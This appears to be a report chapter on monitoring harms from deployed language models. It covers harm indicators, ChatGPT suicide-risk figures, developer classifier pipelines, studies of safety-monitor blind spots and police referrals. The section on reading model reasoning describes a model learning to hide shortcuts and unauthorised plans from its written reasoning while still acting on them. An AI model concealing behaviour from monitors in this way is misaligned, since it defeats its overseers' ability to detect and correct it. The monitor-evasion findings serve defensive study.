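A monitoring team is most likely to overlook human factors. These took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, where security was more prominent. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. A team that takes its indicators from published work could therefore miss harms such as users no longer seeing their friends, even if it is well prepared for hacking.

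### Who can supply the data

Stein and colleagues divide the same subject into three layers, according to where the information arises. One layer, model integration and use, covers which businesses adopt a model and how much they use it. The companies that host models usually hold these data, and governments could ask them for the number of users, the volume of requests, usage by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime. The main drawback is that competitors may learn from these figures where to find customers.

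Application use is what people do with a product built on a model. Governments could ask the companies behind these products what each request is for, such as screening CVs or therapy, and how far the model can use tools such as a web browser. They could also collect anonymised conversations from users who consent. This carries a risk to privacy, and people who know that others will read their conversations may behave differently from everyone else.

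The third layer is incidents and impacts, which outsiders are often better placed to observe. The suggested data include reports of harm, the number of requests a company declines, and the number of accounts it closes. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring a company to report misuse gives it a reason to detect less of it. A fall in closed accounts could therefore mean that misuse has declined or that the company is looking less hard for it.

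The three layers are most informative together. For example, the hosts' data might show that most large employers in a region screen CVs with the same model. A small bias against certain names would then be more serious than it would appear from any one employer's records, because all of those employers would turn down the same applicants.

Stein and colleagues also conclude from their comparison with health care and transport that measurement should lead to action. The US drug regulator can require a new warning label or take a medicine off the market when it finds a problem through monitoring. Hospital incident reporting works best when it is linked to standard corrective actions. Governments could also model routine data collection on the UK's statistics office, which receives aggregated figures from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

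### From a worry to an indicator

Nine decisions are enough to make most worries measurable. For example, staff at a hospital where a language model drafts patients' take-home instructions might worry that the model leaves things out.

1. Name the harm as something an observer could recognise. "Unsafe instructions" is too loose, but "a patient takes the wrong dose because the instructions omitted a change of medicine" is clear.
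2. Name the affected group. Here it is patients whose medicines changed during their stay. In other cases it may include people who never use the system.
3. Define the numerator, which is the number of cases to count. The hospital could count sets of instructions that omit a changed medicine.
4. Define the denominator, which is the number of chances for the harm to occur. It should be all the AI-drafted instructions for patients whose medicines changed. Including every patient would make the rate look lower, because many of them had no change to omit.
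5. Choose a comparison group, such as instructions that doctors wrote unaided in the same months. Doctors forget things too, and the hospital needs to know whether the model is worse.
6. Set a severity scale. It could run from an omission that a pharmacist catches, through one that reaches the patient, to one that puts the patient back in hospital.
7. Set the cadence, meaning how often to measure. Monthly may be enough in normal times, with an extra check after any change to the model or its instructions.
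8. Name an owner who has the authority to stop using the system.
9. Set the threshold for action, and the action. If the model omits more than doctors do for two months running, or one patient comes to serious harm, doctors go back to writing the instructions until someone finds the cause.

The severity scale needs checking against human judgement, especially if software applies it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes let through content that it should have blocked, usually because a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) underestimated the content's severity. A monitor with the same fault would rate serious cases as mild, and the owner might never look at them.

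The last two decisions are easy to put off, as OpenAI's experience with heavy users of ChatGPT shows. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study by OpenAI and an MIT laboratory, posted online in March 2025, that had troubling findings about these users. OpenAI's safety researchers considered reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had suffered. Even if the critics were right about the study, a reminder to take a break is easy to add and does little damage if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the company had agreed beforehand how much evidence would justify such a step, a weak study might have been enough.

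### Monitoring by task or by capability

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and making nine decisions for each would soon exhaust its staff. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring by capability instead. The hospital would group tasks that rely on the same ability of the same model, such as summarising, translating or answering clinical questions, and review their results together.

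They argue that monitoring by task suits an older kind of medical AI. A program that predicts sepsis, for example, learns from the records of particular patients, and its accuracy declines as the patients it serves become less like them. A hospital can expect this decline and watch each program for it. Most developers of large language models never trained them for the hospital's tasks or on its patients, so the hospital can't expect the same decline. Performance depends more on how staff word their requests, how medical knowledge changes and where people use the model. A weakness in the model can also affect many tasks at once.

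Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from clinic visits and write instructions for patients to take home. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three tasks.

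Pooling errors across tasks makes it easier to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose hospital staff check 1,000 documents from each of three tasks and, from experience, expect about 10 in each thousand to have something missing. This month they find 15 in each. For a single task, chance alone would produce 15 or more errors about one month in 12, so its manager could reasonably wait. Across all three tasks, the hospital has found 45 errors where it expected 30, and chance would produce 45 or more less than one month in 100.

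Pooling can also hide a problem. If the take-home instructions had 25 errors, the summaries three and the clinic notes two, the total would still be the expected 30, even though the instructions had become much worse. Those instructions go to patients, who are less likely than doctors to notice that something is missing. It is therefore safer to keep the figures for each task when pooling results by capability, and to set a stricter threshold where an error could do more damage. Kellogg and colleagues would separately monitor very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human check. Their hospital is hypothetical, so it is not yet known how many faults the method would catch in a real one.

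### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

Even this simple result is easy to misreport. ABC7 News' headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, has about the right number but describes a broader group than OpenAI did. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay on *Hamlet* may talk to ChatGPT about suicide without showing any sign of planning it. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice the correct figure. The extra 1.2 million probably came from a separate category, also 0.15% of users, for people who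 seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

The nine decisions help show what OpenAI measured and what its announcement leaves out. The company may have settled some of the missing points internally.

| Decision | In OpenAI's announcement | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Signs that a user may be planning or intending suicide | A definition of harm that the model itself does |
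| Affected group | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week | Ages, countries, and whether the person was already in crisis |
| Numerator | Users with explicit signs in their conversations | People who hide their intentions |
| Denominator | Users active in the week | Figures for a month or a year |
| Comparison group | Older models, for the quality of answers | People in similar distress who do not use ChatGPT |
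| Severity | Explicit signs for users; explicit or implicit signs for messages | Steps from a passing thought to immediate danger |
| Cadence | One initial estimate | A date for the next |
| Owner | The company as a whole | A named person or team |
| Threshold | None | A level at which OpenAI would restrict or change the product |

OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed, and that finding rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. The true figure could be well above or below 1.2 million.

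OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) does not give a newer rate, but it puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rate were still 0.15%, this would mean about 1.35 million people, but the rate may have changed along with the model and its users. *AI in Psychotherapy* makes the same calculation. It also estimates the corresponding number of messages, but miscalculates 0.05% of 2.4 billion as 12 million instead of 1.2 million.

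The newsletter Platformer welcomed the original figures and hoped that OpenAI would publish new ones within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made these harms less common. The request is sensible, but a lower figure could mean that people were in less distress or that they had stopped confiding in a chatbot that kept referring them to a crisis line.

### Whether the model caused, worsened or eased the risk

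The 0.15% figure would be the same whatever mixture of effects the model had on the 1.2 million people. Some may have already been planning suicide and been calmed by the conversation. For others, the model may have strengthened the plan or helped to create it, and for many it may have made no difference.

Comparison with the general population does not help much. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, 5.2% of US adults, or about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in a survey covering one year. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers one week. If the same ChatGPT users showed signs every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%, and if they were different people every week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The survey's figure lies between these extremes, so ChatGPT users could be at either higher or lower risk than other people.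 The survey also asked American adults about their thoughts, while OpenAI looked for explicit signs of planning among users of all ages around the world.

Nor can anyone infer the harm from the number of deaths. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. The great majority of people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide that year. Predicting who will is very difficult, and methods based solely on known risk factors do only slightly better than chance. A count of people who show signs of risk is therefore a weak guide to how many will die, and a weaker one to how many deaths a chatbot caused or prevented.

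People can disagree about the cause of a harm even when they can read the whole conversation. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long discussions with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI. PolitiFact reports that the company denies responsibility and argues that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before using the chatbot. Separating a model's effects from what would have happened anyway requires experiments or repeated surveys, which are covered in the discussion of harms that developers cannot see.

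OpenAI's figures on the quality of ChatGPT's answers come closer to measuring the model's own contribution. The company estimated that its updated model gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it did not give the starting rate. If 10% of answers fell short before the update, 3.5% would fall short after it. If each of the 1.2 million people then received one answer on these subjects in a week, about 42,000 would get a poor one. With a starting rate of 1%, the number would be about 4,200. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the starting rate.

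The company also reported that the new model met its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to real users. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a small difference between two models could reflect who did the rating.

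### Common errors

Participants in NIST's workshops named the streetlight effect as a major problem for monitoring. People look where data are readily available, like someone who searches for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, may be an example. Its main findings, summarized in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), include the average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's servers record time automatically. It is harder, but more important, to find out whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a child talks about suicide, as the company's product for teenagers is supposed to do.

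The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, issued the same day, tested the alerts directly. Testers from the institute, which is part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts came. OpenAI objected that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations. A dozen or so accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing the share of such conversations on linked accounts that led to an alert, and how long the alerts took.

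An indicator may also become less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If regulators judged OpenAI by the average time that teenagers spend on ChatGPT, the company could lower the average by attracting many casual teenage users, while the heaviest users spent as much time on it as before.

Another common error is leaving out the denominator. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Unlike OpenAI's estimate, these cases include real outcomes, and they were reason enough to investigate. But dividing 50 by 800 million users would not give the rate of such crises, because journalists could not have found every case.

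The choice of denominator also changes how common a problem seems. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of all messages, or one in 2,000. It has also said that about 5% of messages concern health. If all the messages with such signs fall within that 5%, they make up one in 100 health messages. The rate across all messages is useful for planning how much traffic to scan, and the rate among health messages for deciding how well a health feature must handle suicide.

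Even with a good denominator, a rate can be hard to interpret without a comparison group. OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they were shown a reminder to take a break. Some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could withhold it from a random selection of long conversations and compare how soon users stop with and without it.

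Averages can hide a small group of people who suffer badly. OpenAI said that teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. If 2% spent three hours a day on it and everyone else spent 11 minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes. That sounds harmless, but among 10 million teenagers, 200,000 would be spending three hours a day with a chatbot.

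High satisfaction can mislead in the same way. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* describes a 2025 survey in which 19.2% of young Americans, about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 91.7% found the advice helpful, perhaps partly because chatbots tend to agree with people. The other 8.3% are about 680,000 young people. A monitoring team should report on such a group separately and find out whether the advice harmed them or just didn't help.

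## Monitoring use from inside the developer

Once a company has chosen which harms to count, it has to find them among millions of conversations. The developer is usually in the best position to do this, because it runs the model and can check a request before the model answers. But harmful conversations are rare and often resemble harmless ones, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and someone has to read users' private messages to sort through them.

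### From a log to a decision

Developers monitor use in stages. Software that is cheap to run checks almost all of it, and people review very little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes practice among this industry body's member developers. The steps below are typical, though companies may combine or reorder them.

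1. The company's servers log the request, the answer and the account.
2. Automatic classifiers score the request before the model replies, and may score the answer as the model writes it.
3. If the score is high, a slower and more capable model rereads the text.
4. A trained member of staff reads what still looks suspicious, together with the surrounding conversation, and decides whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or is harmless.
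5. Investigators look for patterns across the account's other conversations, and for other accounts that the same person may hold.
6. The company acts. It can refuse the request, warn the user, end the chat, restrict or ban the account, or contact someone outside, such as a parent, the emergency services or the police.

The Forum compares the tools for steps two to four, and each has a drawback that another can partly make up for.

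| Tool | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A language model reads the text and answers whether it is harmful | Easy to set up and adjust | Slow and costly across many conversations |
| Trained classifier | A model learns from examples of permitted and forbidden text | Cheaper to run; can stop an answer partway through | Takes time to build |
| Probe | A small program looks for patterns in the main model's internal calculations | Adds very little cost or delay | Usually needs retraining for each new model; may fail on unfamiliar cases |
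| Fixed rules | Software searches for set patterns, such as insecure code | Fast and consistent | Misses whatever depends on context |
| Human reviewer | A person reads the flagged text | Better at ambiguous cases | Slow, and intrudes on privacy |

Some material needs little interpretation, such as known illegal images, which software can detect by comparing files' digital fingerprints (hash-matching). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. In the following quarter, the company made only a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence. US law obliges companies to report child abuse material they find, which explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that software can recognise a known image, whereas someone has to infer from a conversation whether its author means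 to hurt anybody.

Account history helps a developer interpret individual messages. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, the company also takes reports from users, and these can draw attention to an account that its classifiers missed.

A company needs more certainty to ban or report a user than to refuse a request. If software wrongly refuses a nurse's question about knife wounds, the nurse has to rephrase it. A wrongful ban can cut a business off from a tool its staff depend on, and a wrongful report can bring armed police to someone's door. It is therefore reasonable to let software refuse requests but have people decide on bans and reports. OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions. The company also learns of some of its mistakes this way, but not those affecting people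 who gave up or opened another account.

Developers can take useful steps between refusing a request and banning a user. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause gives staff time to read the conversations before making a decision that is harder to reverse.

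### What the developer keeps, and for how long

Most of the later steps depend on the log. The Forum points out that a developer can use stored records to find patterns that classifiers missed and work out why they missed them. For example, investigators who discover a new kind of fraud in June can search May's conversations for it if the company still has them.

A record of the conversation alone may not be enough when a model is part of a larger product or works as an agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that such applications should also log the documents the system retrieved and their sources, the tools it called and what those tools returned. An investigator could then tell whether the model made a bad decision on its own or followed a misleading instruction in a document. The deployer often holds these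 records, so the developer may need the deployer's help to reconstruct what happened.

How long developers keep conversations depends on the product and the contract. Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI by default kept API customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic kept consumer conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them for breaking its rules. A month is long enough to investigate a burst of spam, but it may be too short to investigate someone whose plans develop over several months.

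Keeping every record for years would create other dangers. Thieves could steal the records, staff could misuse them, and governments could demand data that the company would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to 62. In the following six months, the number of requests nearly doubled to 146, which is still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

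Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer does not retain their requests or the model's answers. A hospital might insist on this to protect its patients. The developer can still run a classifier while the model is answering and block a request. But its staff cannot review the exchange afterwards, compare a new request with earlier ones, or search past use for a kind of misuse that the company learns about later. The developer may keep the classifier's score or a count of refusals, if the contract allows, but it can learn little from a sudden rise in refusals without the text of the exchanges.

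In such cases the customer must do most of the monitoring. The contract could require it to keep its own logs for a set period, investigate when the developer warns it of a high score, and name someone to answer questions about an incident. Without such terms, a promise made to protect patients also protects anyone at the hospital who misuses the model.

### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

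Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful conversations. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 900 of them, along with about 100,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 900 out of roughly 100,900, or about 0.9%.

If b is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, f must also be tiny for precision to be high. To reach 50% precision with one classifier in this example, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless conversations.

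A second check is usually a more practical solution. Suppose the developer runs it only on conversations the classifier flagged, and it has the same recall and false-positive rate as the classifier but makes independent errors. It would confirm 810 of the 900 harmful conversations and wrongly confirm about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones. Precision would rise to nearly 45%, but the share of harmful conversations caught would fall from 90% to 81%. The table also shows how long people would need to review the results at five minutes each.

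| Checks | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Human review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% | About 8,400 hours |
| Two checks with independent errors | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% | About 150 hours |
| Two checks, where the later one repeats a fifth of the false alarms | 810 | About 20,000 | 4% | About 1,700 hours |

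The bottom row is closer to what a developer should expect. Real checks make many of the same mistakes because they are trained on similar examples and respond to similar features of the text. The words in a novel's murder scene could set off a classifier, and a more capable model may also rate the scene as dangerous if it is given only that passage. The checks become more independent if they use different information, such as when the slower one processes the whole conversation or the account's history.

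When a developer acts on an alarm from either of two checks, shared blind spots reduce the benefit of the second check. If each check misses 10% of harmful conversations and their errors are independent, the two together miss only 1%. If both miss the same 10%, they catch no more than one check would.

### How monitors perform in recent tests

A high recall score can also overstate how much harm a monitor prevents, because flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents none. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately for harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered.

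The test used 647 harmful requests from three public collections, each written in three versions that differed only in how explicitly they stated the request. Karne put every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, eight times, and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 requests in their most explicit form and 340 in their least explicit form. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. To compare them fairly, Karne set each one to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

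All seven monitors did worse on the requests that the model answered, which matter more than those it refused. For the least explicit versions, Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, flagged 26% of the refused requests but only 4% of the answered ones. The strongest, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 63% and 55%. The model always refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were less so, and even the best monitor missed 153 of these. Two automated graders agreed that the model gave a harmful answer to 86% of the 344, so most were not just milder questions that deserved an answer.

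Karne also tested pairs of monitors, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. When an alarm from either monitor was enough to trigger action and the total false-positive rate was held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor. Using all seven was worse, with 184 of the 344 requests getting through. The errors probably coincide because the model and the monitors all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm.

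Training can shrink the blind spot. Karne retrained one monitor on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its recall on the requests the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. A version trained only on the harmful requests reached 98% but raised more false alarms.

These results probably understate what a developer's full pipeline can catch. The monitors judged single requests, whereas a developer can also check the model's answers, where harmful content may be easier to spot, and the account's history. Leading developers also have unpublished monitors. The method is still the right one for them to copy, because a monitor with a reported recall of 95% on a mixture of requests may miss many of the harmful requests that the model answers.

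A monitor can also look better than it is because it raises more alarms. One that flags everything has perfect recall. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, removed this advantage by treating the model's refusals as alarms. If a model refused 5% of harmless requests, for example, they set the monitor to flag 5% of them too, and compared how many harmful requests each caught.

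One study tested 38 ways of detecting harm from the internal calculations of 15 open-weight models. Readings taken just before the model began its reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32%. This apparently useful gain of 12 percentage points equals the share of harmful requests that the model answered and the monitor caught, minus the share that the model refused and the monitor missed. If the monitor missed a tenth of the refused requests, for instance, it would lose 3.2 points and would have to catch about 22% of the answered ones to reach 44%.

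Part of the real gain came from how the researchers counted refusals. They looked for stock phrases such as an apology, so a reply that hedged or declined in other words counted as an answer. The readings also tracked each model's own decision to refuse, so such a monitor is weakest when a model is fully willing to help, which is when the developer most needs it.

Readings taken earlier, at the end of the user's request, depended much less on whether the model was about to refuse. But with these readings, Latent Guard, the best-known monitor of this type, did worse in every model than a simple classifier based on which words the request contained. Mishra and colleagues tested the monitors on requests reworded to differ from their training examples. This is a hard test but a fair one, since real users will also write requests unlike those examples. A developer considering a probe should first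 find out whether a simple word-based classifier does as well.

Neither study deals with harm that builds up slowly in a conversation that breaks no rule. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor cannot tell from a transcript whether a user has been psychologically harmed, since much depends on the person. They look instead for eight risky model behaviors, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, or promising always to agree with the user.

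To train the detector, the team generated 47,062 model responses and had language models label them for each of the eight behaviours. One person also labelled 644 of the responses to check the results. In the best version, a simple classifier picked out likely cases and a language model judged only those. On responses kept back for testing, this version had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%. On WildChat, the classifier reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%, a large saving for a company with millions of conversations to check.

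The precision would be lower in ordinary use because the team deliberately tested on responses in which the behaviours were common. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the test cases were positive. A precision of 86% and a recall of 76% would then imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If the behaviour occurred in only 1% of real responses, precision would drop to about 13%. The team could not measure recall in real conversations because nobody had labelled the responses that the detector did not flag.

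Low precision does less harm here than in a search for criminals, because the company does not have to act against any user. The detected behaviours tended to cluster within conversations, so a developer could look for chats where they recur and compare their frequency before and after a change to the model. If claims of having emotions appear twice as often in a new version's output, the developer can retrain it without determining which users were harmed.

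### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it. This is particularly useful when the model is an agent, because its reasoning may reveal an unauthorised plan before it carries the plan out. But if a developer penalises a model during training for writing about bad behaviour, the model may learn to leave the behaviour out of its reasoning and go on doing it.

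A developer could accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Suppose the developer penalises the model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to its reasoning. The model might then mention fewer shortcuts while taking as many as before, and a monitor that relied on the reasoning would record a large improvement.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid training that encourages models to hide their reasoning. Developers can also check for this problem by comparing a model's reasoning with a log of its actions. If shortcuts appear less often in the reasoning but just as often in the log, the monitor has become less reliable and the model is no safer.

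### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers are built to detect harms that somebody has already thought of. To find unexpected ones, a company needs a broad view of how people use its model, preferably without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model reads the conversations and people see only descriptions of large groups of them.

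1. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a description, and arranges the clusters under broader topics.
4. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different users, because a description of a small group could identify someone.
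5. Claude audits the remaining descriptions for private information before any analyst sees them.

To measure accuracy, the team created 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages on topics it had chosen in advance. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that its broad picture of use is reliable, but the test didn't measure the share of harmful conversations that Clio finds. A system could estimate the share of conversations about cooking and coding accurately while missing a few hundred about poisoning.

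The minimum group size makes that gap hard to close. If the minimum were 1,000 users, a new fraud involving 300 people would not appear. Lowering the minimum would reveal the fraud but would also make it easier to recognise individuals in harmless groups. A company can set stricter limits for general research than for safety investigations, as long as only a few authorised staff can see the more detailed results.

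Clio has helped Anthropic's safety team find misuse that was visible only across accounts, such as a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. None of the network's conversations broke the rules individually. The team also used Clio to find kinds of harmless conversations that its classifiers tended to flag, including those in which job seekers asked about their own CVs or players of fantasy games discussed combat. Correcting such errors means that reviewers have to read fewer innocent people's messages.

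Anthropic also excludes from Clio any customers whose contracts rule out data retention. Clio's results therefore describe only the use that the company is allowed to study, which may differ from use in hospitals, banks and law firms.

### When to tell the police

The hardest decision in the pipeline is whether to report a user who may be about to hurt someone. The company may miss a chance to prevent an attack if it stays silent, but if it reports too readily, police will question people who were writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help. Reducing one error increases the other unless the company's staff get better at telling dangerous users from harmless ones.

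In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a Canadian teenager. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. About eight months later, according to Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban. Police in British Columbia confirmed to the Vancouver Sun that OpenAI had approached them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

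O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The automated system had passed the account to human reviewers, who did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, writes that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. If so, the automated and human reviews both worked, and the outcome depended on where the company had set its threshold for referral.

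OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. It no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new rules. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

According to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts on its criteria several months earlier, so it may have changed the rule before the attack. A company that loosens such a rule should also apply the new version to accounts it has already banned. The search would be limited because reviewers have already marked the worrying cases, but it is possible only if the company has kept the conversations.

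The attacker also continued to use ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her. The company has a system for recognising banned users who return, but found her second account only after police had published her name. When a company bans someone without telling anyone else, it may no longer be able to monitor a person it has just judged to be dangerous. Reporting the person to the police avoids this problem, and in less urgent cases the company may be able to tell someone else. OpenAI has alerts for parents, and in February it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

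To illustrate the effect of a lower reporting threshold with invented numbers, suppose that staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk and that 20 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 people, including 10 of the 20. Under a looser rule, it reports 2,000, including 16 of the 20. The looser rule identifies six more attackers but adds 1,794 needless reports, or about 300 for each additional attacker. If a report prevents an attack half the time, the looser rule prevents three more attacks, and it is worthwhile if one attack is at least 598 times as bad as one needless report.

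Many people would accept that exchange to prevent a mass shooting. But the harm of needless reports grows with their number, because police who receive hundreds of them may stop taking them seriously. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so miss any encouragement it would have given them to seek help. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that unannounced police visits can distress young people. Such visits can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

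In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described to ChatGPT his plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, police found that she had saved many threatening messages from him. OpenAI had seen only what he typed into ChatGPT, but the police could check it against evidence the company could not have had. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

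The other case is less clear. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, after OpenAI had informed the FBI. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag, and that his lawyer denies his guilt. The lawyer objects that investigators received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case said the records there had the same gap.

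A company that reports a user should hand over both sides of the relevant conversation. The model's replies may show that the user was taking part in a fictional scene, or that the model encouraged a plan the user had only hinted at. Leaving them out makes it harder for a court to judge the user's intentions and keeps the company's own product out of the investigation.

Privacy is a reason to limit what the company reads as well as what it passes on. The classifiers scan everyone's messages, and at the error rates in the earlier illustration, most of the people whose conversations a reviewer opens have done nothing wrong. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access and requires them to use secure systems and keep what they read confidential. These rules protect users against careless or curious staff, but do less for users who never expected a person to read their conversations. Futurism's *Too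 Little, Too Late* also criticizes the company for giving few details of how its referral system works.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It has over 900 million weekly users, so this is about one referral for every 4.5 million users, which means the company is not reporting people on a large scale. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure and did not reveal how many referrals led to charges. The number of referrals cannot show whether the threshold is right, because careful and careless reviewers could both produce 200.

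Measuring the two errors would require following up with the police. To estimate needless reports, OpenAI could ask each force whether it found a real threat, and record the answer even when there was no arrest. Missed threats are harder to count, but the company could work with police after every serious attack to check whether the attacker had an account, whether a classifier had flagged it, and what the reviewers decided. The Tumbler Ridge case came to light this way only because the attack was so terrible that the company went back to check.

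## Finding harms the developer cannot see

A developer can search its own records, but these end when the user closes the chat. They do not show whether a patient followed bad advice, who got a phone call in a cloned voice, or what people do with a model they have downloaded. Outsiders use news reports, complaints, donated conversations, tests of models' answers, surveys and experiments to look for such harms. A news report can reveal that a harm exists, but researchers usually need a survey to find out how common it is and an experiment to find out whether the model caused it.

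### Incident databases

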